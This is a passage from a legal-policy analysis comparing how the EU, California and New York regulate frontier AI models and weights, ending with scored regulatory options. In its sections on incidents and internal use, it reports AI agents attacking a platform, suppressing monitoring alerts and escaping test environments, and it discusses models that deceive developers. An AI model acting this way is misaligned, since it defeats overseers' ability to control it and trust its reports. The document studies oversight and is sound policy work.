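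Such duties will also stop or delay harmless releases. Suppose developers publish 1,000 models a year, two of which are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On average, it would stop 1.8 dangerous models and about 50 harmless ones. If officials could test only the 20 most capable models, and both dangerous ones were among them, the test would wrongly flag only about one harmless model. A narrow duty is therefore much easier to defend than a general one, although capability is hard to measure in advance and a small model can also be dangerous.

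Gomes objects that restrictions fall hardest on countries that cannot train their own models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the graphics chips that AI models usually run on. Without open weights, many institutions would have to send their data to foreign providers or use unsupervised alternatives. One country's rules also cannot stop a developer in another country from publishing weights.

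These arguments are strong against a ban but weaker against a short delay for a few models, which a government could lift if it proved mistaken, because nobody can reverse a mistaken publication. A delay would still do some harm, since a clinic waiting for a translation model does not recover the lost months. A fixed deadline for the decision would limit that harm, and so would letting developers publish smaller models while officials examine the largest. Gomes would instead put safeguards into the chips, so that developers could distribute weights widely while officials monitored how people ran them. That might eventually make some published models recallable, but chips already in use would continue to run weights without these safeguards.

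## Laws that regulate AI models by name

A legislature can define an AI model in a statute and attach duties to that definition without deciding whether model weights are goods, software or speech. The EU did this in its AI Act of 2024, California in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) of 2025, and New York in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws identify the most advanced models by the computing power used to train them. They differ on what a model is, who is responsible for it, and whether duties begin before anyone outside the company can use it.

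### Where a model ends and a system begins

The EU AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. Under *Recital 97*, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. A chatbot is therefore a system that contains a model. AI agents usually contain a general-purpose model, and the European Commission explains that agents normally count as systems because they have some form of interface.

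California and New York instead define an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. This closely follows the definition of an AI *system* from the OECD, an intergovernmental body. Sun and colleagues found that most official definitions derive from the OECD's, and that the OECD's 2024 explanation uses "model" for several things, including a part of a system and a representation of the world. Read literally, the state definition excludes a weights file on a drive, because the file infers nothing until code runs it. Both states avoid most of this difficulty by defining "model weight" separately and mentioning weights where they matter, for example in the rules on theft.

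The AI Act defines general-purpose models but doesn't define "model" itself. Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as its trained parameters plus its architecture, which makes most components easy to classify. The model includes the small sets of weights that fine-tuning adds, but not a system prompt or a database that the model searches while answering. Filters are harder to classify because a filter that blocks dangerous requests may itself be a trained network. Sun and colleagues allow in one passage that such a filter may be part of the model, but elsewhere they assign filters to the system.

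The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models lists filters among the safety measures a provider may use. A provider can therefore meet its duties for a model partly through components that would be missing from a stolen copy of the weights.

The boundary can also determine what a remedy covers. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, built a database of numerical "faceprints" from billions of online photographs. An American settlement restricted access to the database but let Clearview keep selling its recognition algorithm. Regulators in the EU, Canada and Australia objected to the faceprints themselves, which they treated as biometric data. Sun and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to differences in privacy law.

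### General-purpose models in the EU

A general-purpose model must be able to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* (2025) summarises the Commission's guidelines, which use 10²³ training operations as a rough threshold for general-purpose models that can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, even if training it took 10²⁴ operations.

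The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model does not pose such a risk.

Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

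The Act waives the duties to keep documentation and inform other companies if the provider publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Under the guidelines, providers that charge for the model do not qualify for this exemption. The exemption also never covers systemic-risk models. The American export rule exempted published weights of any size, so the EU is stricter with the most advanced open-weight models than that rule was.

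The Commission can demand documents from a provider. If these are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It may request access through a programming interface or other "appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Act does not mention weights here. Hosted access is enough to check a model's answers, but not always to test how easily fine-tuning removes its safeguards. "Appropriate technical means" is probably broad enough to cover the access such a test needs. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

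The duties for models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission (2025), models placed on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Amendments in 2026 postponed most rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, but do not appear to have changed the dates for models.

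### California and New York

SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", who have trained, or started to train, a general model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, whose corporate group had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

New York's legislature originally chose a different test, which also required computing costs of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026, she signed an amended version that copies California's definitions. The two laws require identical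 safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and must then follow it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

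- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, and of outside evaluators' role in them, before or when it deploys a new model. It does not need either state's approval to deploy, and neither law sets a maximum acceptable level of risk.

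| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁵ operations for systemic risk | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Who is responsible | Provider that places the model on the EU market | Developer that trained it or began to | Developer that trained it or began to |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
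| Official access | Documents and the model | Developers' reports | Developers' reports, and more if the regulator requires it |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The penalty clauses in both states apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trained a frontier model and concealed an incident would break the law but face no civil penalty under those clauses. A smaller company could easily train such a model, because a start-up can raise billions from investors long before it earns $500 million a year.

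Both laws allow developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Neither law requires them to send that version to the state, although investigators could demand it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The criticism is fair, because officials who see only a company's summary of its own tests cannot judge the quality of those tests. New York is creating an office, to be funded by large developers, within its Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lets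 the office require additional reports but does not expressly let it test a model.

### Computing power as a measure of danger

The mixture-of-experts model in the earlier export example has a trillion parameters but took only 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. It would be a general-purpose model below the systemic-risk threshold in the EU, and far below the frontier-model threshold in California and New York. Even if it turned out to be exceptionally good at breaking into networks, neither state could use its frontier-model law to require a safety report.

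The Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) list the criteria in *Catastrophic Liability*, including benchmark results, autonomy and market impact. The Act presumes a high market impact once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Kierans and colleagues complain that the grounds for designation are otherwise mostly unclear. That uncertainty is a disadvantage for developers, but it lets officials act on what a model can do.

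A fixed number also becomes outdated. The Commission can change its threshold without new legislation. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The version of SB 53 archived by AGORA directs the department to consider whether developers can work out in advance if they are covered, and whether outsiders can check. As with the export threshold, developers can work this out in advance from computing power, but outsiders can check it less easily. A capability test makes it hard for developers to know in advance, because nobody knows the result until the model exists. A computing threshold combined with a power to add dangerous models below it, as in the EU, is therefore better than either test alone.

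### Models made from other models

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the company can use up to 2 × 10²⁵ without becoming a provider.

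Removing a model's safeguards might take 10²¹ operations, which is 1/20,000 of that allowance. Sun and colleagues likewise object that brief fine-tuning can remove safeguards, while much longer training may change little. The rule also seems not to cover gradual change. Three companies could each add 30% of the original training compute in turn, nearly doubling the total, without any of them adding more than a third.

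The state laws leave a different gap. Suppose a start-up downloads a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tunes it with another 10²². Both laws count the original training as well as later changes, so the new version seems to be a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations, and the start-up has used far fewer. The new version therefore appears to be a regulated model without a regulated developer, since the original developer did not make or deploy it.

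A distilled model avoids the state laws more easily than the export rule because the state laws never count the computing power used to train the original model. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million, but the final version dropped this provision.

### Models that stay inside the company

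Most of the duties that the EU AI Act (2024) sets for models begin when a provider places a model on the market, which the Act defines as first making it available in the EU. The term comes from product law, but it works reasonably well for hosted models because the recitals expressly list programming interfaces, along with downloads and physical copies, as ways of placing a model on the market. EU regulators therefore do not have to settle the question, which arises in American law, of whether a foreign user of a hosted model has received anything.

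The term is harder to apply when a company does not release a model. The guidelines generally exclude a model used only internally if it is not essential to a product or service and does not affect individuals' rights. Weil gives the example of a financial company whose staff use a model to prepare investment recommendations. Customers do not use the model directly, but it is covered because the service depends on it.

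An AI laboratory might use an unreleased model to write code and design its successor. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act provides that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", which suggests that internal use is covered. But recitals are not binding on their own, and a laboratory would rely on the Act's definition, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Kierans and colleagues argue that systemic risks can arise during training itself, as a model acquires the ability to deceive people or get around safety measures. If they are right, obligations that begin only when a model reaches the market may come too late.

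The state laws are better in this respect. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training. A large developer's framework must cover risks from internal use, and the developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months.

Their incident rules are much weaker, as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days and accessed five customer datasets. SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. No injury was reported, and the damage was far below the level of a catastrophe.

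The remaining possibility is a clause on models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI could argue that agents that escape from a test environment have not necessarily deceived anyone. The clause fits another episode better. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the state's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

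California sued under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which have no such injury threshold. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. A duty to report any escape from a test environment would have given officials this information earlier, without an investigation.

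### Weights that the developer no longer controls

The same injury requirement applies to theft. If a foreign intelligence service copies a laboratory's best model, the laboratory has no duty under the theft clause to tell California or New York until someone is hurt. By then, the laboratory may not know that its model was involved. New York's June 2025 bill would have required a report if the theft or escape of weights showed an increased risk of critical harm. The EU's code of practice is also stricter and calls for providers of systemic-risk models to report the theft of weights within five days.

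Both state laws require large developers to describe how they secure "unreleased model weights". Neither law defines a release, though export law does. If "unreleased" describes the weights, the duty covers every closed-weight model, including those the public can use through a hosted service. If it describes the model, the duty ends when the hosted service opens, even though the weights are still secret and worth stealing. The first reading makes much more sense, and the legislatures could have ensured it by writing "unpublished weights".

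A leaked model may have no provider under the AI Act, which defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. If a thief posts online a model that a laboratory developed for internal use, the laboratory has not placed it on the market and the thief has not developed it. The model could then be available throughout Europe without a provider for the Commission to investigate or order to act.

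Nuclear law offers a possible solution. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, and suggest a similar principle for AI companies. A legislature could apply it to stolen weights, making a developer's responsibility depend on how well it guarded the file rather than on whether it had launched a product.

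New York's law also uses the concept of ownership. A large developer must renew its disclosure statement with the state whenever "ownership of the frontier model is transferred", but the law does not define ownership of a model. Selling the weights along with all rights to them would presumably count as a transfer, but publishing them probably would not, since the developer keeps whatever rights it had. An exclusive licence could be argued either way.

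### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override both state laws. President Trump has already tried to discourage such laws with a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge those that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but federal agencies could weaken SB 53 through procurement, because the law does not apply where it conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with the federal government.

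In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would suspend some state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes it as barring states from "targeting the development of AI models". That wording would probably block state rules on training and internal use. A state could argue that a report due at deployment concerns a model's release and not its development, although developers must do much of the work for that report before release.

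Senate negotiators went further in a September draft. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft appears to have become law. The Senate draft would replace state disclosure rules with a power to block models, which neither California nor New York gave its own regulators. Whether it improved safety would depend largely on how willing federal officials were to use that power.

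## Which classification best supports safety oversight

No existing legal category gives officials adequate oversight of a model from training to publication. A dedicated statute is the best alternative for readers who care most about preventing harm, while rules on the systems people build from models are slightly better for those who care most about restraining government.

### Six criteria

A good law would apply before deployment and to internal use. Kierans and colleagues warn that laboratories may use their best models internally for long periods to speed up work on the next model, with broad permissions and out of regulators' sight. Those periods may be getting longer. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

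The law should also cover both copies of a model's weights and hosted access to the model. A criminal could get help breaking into a bank from either one, and a developer could avoid a law that covered only one by offering the other.

Someone other than the developer should be able to inspect the model. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) point out in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that a developer's test result is a lower bound on what a model can do, because it records what the developer's own prompts and tools brought out. An outsider with better tools may find capabilities the developer missed.

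It should be clear who is responsible for a model after someone modifies it, because the dangerous version may not be the one the developer tested.

The remedy should still work after something has gone wrong. Damages alone are not enough, partly because a large enough disaster would cost more than any developer could pay.

Finally, the law should survive a legal challenge and limit arbitrary use. A rule protects nobody while a court has suspended it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says companies tend to game rules that look arbitrary or comply with them selectively. This criterion conflicts with early intervention, because officials who act earlier will have less evidence of harm.

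### One model in five states

The legal position of a model's weights can change while the file stays the same. For example, suppose an American laboratory trains a model called Heron with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. From January, only its own engineers use it. In April the laboratory opens a hosted service to customers in the United States and Europe, and in July it licenses the weights to a hospital group in Brazil. In October an employee sells a copy to a foreign rival. A year later the laboratory publishes the weights.

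| Category | Held internally | Hosted | Licensed | Stolen | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Little, unless officials impose a licence requirement | Disputed | Licence mainly for embargoed countries and forbidden users | Thief may have exported illegally | Usually none |
| First Amendment claim | Weak | Better for answers than for weights | Weak | Weak for the thief | Strongest, above all for research |
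| Copyright in memorised works | Owner may have a claim but is unlikely to discover it | Possible claims over weights and answers | Each copy may infringe | Thief's copy may infringe | Every distributor may infringe |
| Anti-circumvention | Doubtful | Covers breaking a login, but little else | Doubtful | Possible if the thief broke encryption | None |
| Trade secret | Strong | Protects weights, but usually not answers | Strong if the hospitals promise secrecy | Claims against the thief and knowing recipients | None |
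| Product liability | None without supply to others | Yes in the EU, disputed in the US | Possible, as a component | Unlikely against the laboratory | Probable in the EU if commercial, uncertain in the US |
| AI statutes | California and New York, with the EU disputed | All three | All three | State reports only after an injury | All three, but few duties on modifiers |

An order would work best in January, when the laboratory could obey it by switching off its own servers, but that is also when officials have the fewest powers. The California and New York statutes apply by then, though they require documents and do not give officials the right to run the model.

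Trade secret law fits stolen weights best, and in October it gives the laboratory a strong claim against the thief. But the laboratory decides whether to bring that claim, and a company about to sell shares may prefer not to publicize a theft. Prosecutors can bring charges only if they learn what happened, so trade secret law protects the public only when the owner chooses to disclose the theft.

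### What publication changes

When the laboratory publishes Heron, it gives up its trade secret, and most export controls no longer apply to the file. The laboratory also gains its best First Amendment argument, because it is now addressing the public. In the EU, it may become liable as the supplier of a product.

Each of these rules is sensible on its own. Officials gain little by licensing the export of something anyone can download, and a fact that everyone knows is no longer a secret. Free-speech law exists largely for people who address an audience, and those who supply a product should answer for its defects. The rules' combined effect is still perverse for safety, because publishing the weights is irreversible and also frees the laboratory from most controls on distribution. A legislature could correct this by imposing duties that apply before publication, without changing any of the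 older rules.

### Secret technology and expression

Suppose the laboratory sues the thief for stealing secret technology, then a year later challenges a licensing rule for published models by calling the same weights expression. The two positions are compatible because weights, like an unpublished novel, can be both secret and expressive. A trade secret court asks whether the information is valuable because others don't have it, while a First Amendment court asks whether the government is restricting communication, and these questions are independent.

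The positions become inconsistent when they rely on contradictory factual claims. If the laboratory told the first court that nobody could learn anything from the weights without its private tools, it could not honestly tell the second court that researchers everywhere study such files to learn how models work. It also could not honestly assure novelists that no text can be recovered from the weights, and then claim damages from the thief for exposing private documents from the training data.

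Statements about control are harder to judge. A publisher may say in an injury case that it had no control over a stranger's fine-tuned version, and in a contract case that its licence forbids that kind of fine-tuning. Both can be true, because the publisher may have a legal right that it can't enforce in practice. The judge has to decide whether the rule in question concerns legal or practical control.

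Under the doctrine of judicial estoppel, American courts can hold a party to a position it took in an earlier case. In *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to let New Hampshire argue for a river boundary that contradicted one it had agreed to in an earlier case. The Court considered whether the positions clearly conflicted, whether the earlier court had accepted the first, and whether the change would give New Hampshire an unfair advantage. A laboratory that persuaded one court that its weights communicate nothing could therefore have trouble arguing in a later case that they communicate something. It would have more freedom to change its position if the first court had rejected its argument.

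### Adapting existing categories case by case

One option is to pass no new law and let judges and agencies apply the old categories as disputes arise. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, comes close to this view. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks invited Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily but told them to stop asking for an approval process that would supersede product liability. He thinks liability and market pressure already discipline developers. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he described fears about AI as "becoming a panic".

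Under existing negligence law, voluntary standards can acquire some legal force without any action by Congress. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which an American court faulted a tugboat for having no working radio receiver, although tugs commonly lacked one, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, a jury could find a laboratory negligent for skipping an inexpensive test that a voluntary standard recommends, even if none of its competitors runs that test.

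But liability law applies only after an injury has occurred and a plaintiff can connect it to the model. If engineers misuse Heron in January, the victims may never learn that the model exists. Nuclear law also shows the limits of compensation. According to Kierans and colleagues, the United States caps liability for nuclear accidents at the insurance available to the industry, but the cap does not reduce the damage an accident could cause.

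Adapting old legal categories case by case doesn't necessarily restrain government either. Judges give reasons and hear both sides, but agencies can also stretch an old category, as the Commerce Department did with its June 2026 order.

### Regulating uses and whole systems

Another option is to regulate the uses of models rather than the models themselves. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, would by default apply existing law to AI applications in particular industries. A banking regulator would oversee a lending system based on Heron, for example, and a medical regulator would oversee a diagnostic one. The same oversight would apply whether the bank had downloaded the weights or paid for hosted access.

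One argument against controlling the model comes from the R Street Institute, which says that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Inspectors can track physical goods by serial number, assess the building that stores them, and visit later to see how the buyer uses them. But the provider of a hosted model may know only a customer's email and IP addresses. Customers can disguise their location, and an American customer can forward the model's answers to anyone.

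These are good reasons not to regulate a hosted model by its users' nationality, but the model can still be controlled. The provider can cut off access through its servers, as Anthropic did for every customer within hours, and inspectors can visit the buildings where unpublished weights are stored. The institute's complaint about arbitrariness is stronger. The government restricted Anthropic's models but not OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although the same technique reportedly worked on both. An executive order issued shortly before had also ruled out mandatory licensing of frontier models.

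Riegler and colleagues give a technical reason to look beyond the model. Its abilities depend partly on its harness, meaning the prompts, tools and checking programs around it. They planted nine flaws in a program and asked a small model to find them. The model triggered none of the flaws on its own, but a full pipeline built around it found all nine. The experiment is limited because the researchers had tuned the pipeline on that program and conventional software did most of the work. The researchers also cite a comparison in which different harnesses around the same model produced success rates from 20% to 80%.

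Riegler and colleagues conclude that whoever controls a system and can foresee its behaviour should have to assess what it can do. European law already contains versions of this principle. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for example, requires manufacturers to check the components they build into their products, including free and open-source software. But someone who assembles a harness may have no duty under the AI Act, because the test for when a modifier becomes a provider is based on the computing power used in training, and a harness uses none.

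However, Riegler and colleagues want duties on systems to supplement restrictions on models, which they call necessary but not sufficient. Criminals will ignore a duty to assess their own harnesses. For open weights, Riegler and colleagues want developers to do their most thorough testing before release, since developers will have no control over the weights afterwards.

Restricting one model may delay the spread of its capabilities only briefly. Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026 and limited it to selected partners. On 30 April the UK's AI Security Institute reported that another developer's model had scored 71.4% on expert cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos.

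### Protecting open weights

Supporters of open-weight models argue that the law should protect publishing weights because publication lets outsiders examine a model without the developer's permission. Riegler and colleagues make a similar argument for publishing their own testing tools. If researchers needed approval to use such tools, independent evaluation would depend on the institutions whose claims the researchers were checking.

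Gomes adds that restrictions may move activity out of sight and gives two examples. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. Between October 2024 and May 2025, one network smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips.

Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but neither shows that restricting weights would increase the total risk. The survey concerned public AI tools at work, and an employee who secretly uses a chatbot to write a memo is not much like a criminal group running an unfiltered model. In the smuggling case, the Justice Department dismantled the network. Gomes's argument is most persuasive against a restriction that leaves legitimate users with no alternative. Gomes also considers restricting weights while subsidising access to monitored cloud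 services, and expects this to keep more activity where officials can audit it.

The main weakness of protecting open weights as a form of oversight is that it doesn't help anyone inspect a model the developer chooses not to publish. Heron would stay inside the laboratory for its first months, and nobody outside would have a right to examine it. Scrutiny after publication is valuable, but by then the model can't be withdrawn.

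### Enacting a dedicated regime

Rozenshtein argues that Congress must provide "meaningful standards and a defined process" if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off as national-security assets. Such a statute would not depend on whether weights are goods, technology or speech, although a court could still ask whether the First Amendment limits how officials use it.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and called for mandatory outside testing of models above a computing threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up those dangers. The government could block a model only because of these four risks, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism.

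The second version, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, goes further. Parekh describes its five parts:

- developers assess a frontier model's risks whenever they start training it or using it internally;
- the government or licensed outsiders test the model, with power to block both its release and internal training;
- outside evaluators work inside laboratories with access similar to that of employees;
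- laboratories wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one;
- models that pass a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security can't proceed.

Amodei suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. If Heron finished training on 1 January, the laboratory would have to wait until March or April. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety and security work. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

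Sacks calls the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would get rules that keep out smaller ones. He argues that testing and evaluation are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If compliance cost $20 million a year, for example, it would take 0.2% of revenue at a laboratory earning $10 billion but 20% at a start-up earning $100 million. He is especially worried about the many small custom models that businesses build for themselves.

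The objection would be very strong against a law covering every model, but it is weaker against Amodei's plan, which, according to Parekh, applies only to companies at or near the frontier. The plan would not apply to a business that adapts a small model to sort invoices. A start-up near the frontier would still face the cost, but the government could pay for its tests and recover the money through fees on larger companies.

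Safety advocates reply to Sacks that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. This is also a problem for Amodei's plan. Extending the law to small models would strengthen Sacks's objection about cost, but exempting them would leave some dangerous models unsupervised. The EU sets a computing threshold but can also add particular models below it, which would be a reasonable compromise here too.

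Capture can also mean that an industry writes rules that suit it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether AI companies should police themselves and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues from the safety side that the terms of a leaked Anthropic bill are "not good". Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft put the company's earlier framework into legislative language and left out some of what it wanted. Sacks and Mowshowitz object to Anthropic's influence for nearly opposite reasons. Both objections are reasons for Congress to take advice from people with no stake in an AI laboratory, but neither shows that a dedicated law is a bad idea.

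The waiting period also needs a workable definition. Lorica asks whether a ban on self-improving AI would cover a coding agent that helps with a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Amodei's version is narrower because it would restrict particular models for a fixed time, but officials would still have to decide what counts as "significantly more capable" and which internal tasks improve the next model.

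A federal law may soon become more likely. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the politics to change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, although President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories. Representative Trahan has updated a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to set a federal floor, which Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei also wants. A federal floor normally leaves states free to adopt stricter rules.

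### How the positions compare

The scores below are judgements. A position scores 0 on a criterion it mostly fails, 1 on one it partly meets, and 2 on one it mostly meets. Each score is for a position on its own, although a legislature could combine them.

| Criterion | Existing categories | Uses and systems | Open weights protected | Dedicated regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies early and to internal use | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
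| Covers copies and hosted access | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Permits inspection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Names who is responsible after modification | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Has a remedy that still works afterwards | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Survives challenge and limits arbitrary use | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 8 | 3 | 9 |

The dedicated regime scores only 1 for modification because Amodei's plan concentrates on frontier companies, and third parties who fine-tune published weights usually aren't frontier companies. It also scores only 1 for restraint because a power to block publication could be challenged under the First Amendment, and nobody yet knows how well the promised protections against favouritism would work. Protecting open weights would score higher if the hardware safeguards that Gomes proposes were already widespread.

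If early intervention counts three times as much as any other criterion, the dedicated regime leads rules on uses and systems by 13 points to 8. Extra weight on restraint favors those rules instead. If restraint has weight w and every other criterion has weight 1, the dedicated regime scores 8 + w and the rules on uses and systems score 6 + 2w. The two tie when w is 2, and the rules lead when w is higher.

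Under the six criteria, openness raises a score only where it helps inspection. Some readers also value people's freedom to use and study a model without permission. If that freedom were a seventh criterion, counted equally with the others, system rules and protection for open weights would each score 2 on it. The dedicated regime would score 1, because it leaves most models unrestricted but can block the most powerful. The dedicated regime and system rules would then tie at 10 overall. Protection for open weights would still score below system rules, however much this freedom counted, because system rules also leave people free to publish. Supporters of open weights therefore have good reason to support duties on the companies that build systems from those weights.

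The dedicated regime's low score for restraint depends on how Congress writes the law. Published criteria, a short deadline for each decision and a quick appeal to a court could raise that score from 1 to 2. The regime's total would then be 8 + 2w, where w is the weight a reader gives to restraint, and it would stay two points ahead of system rules at any value of w.
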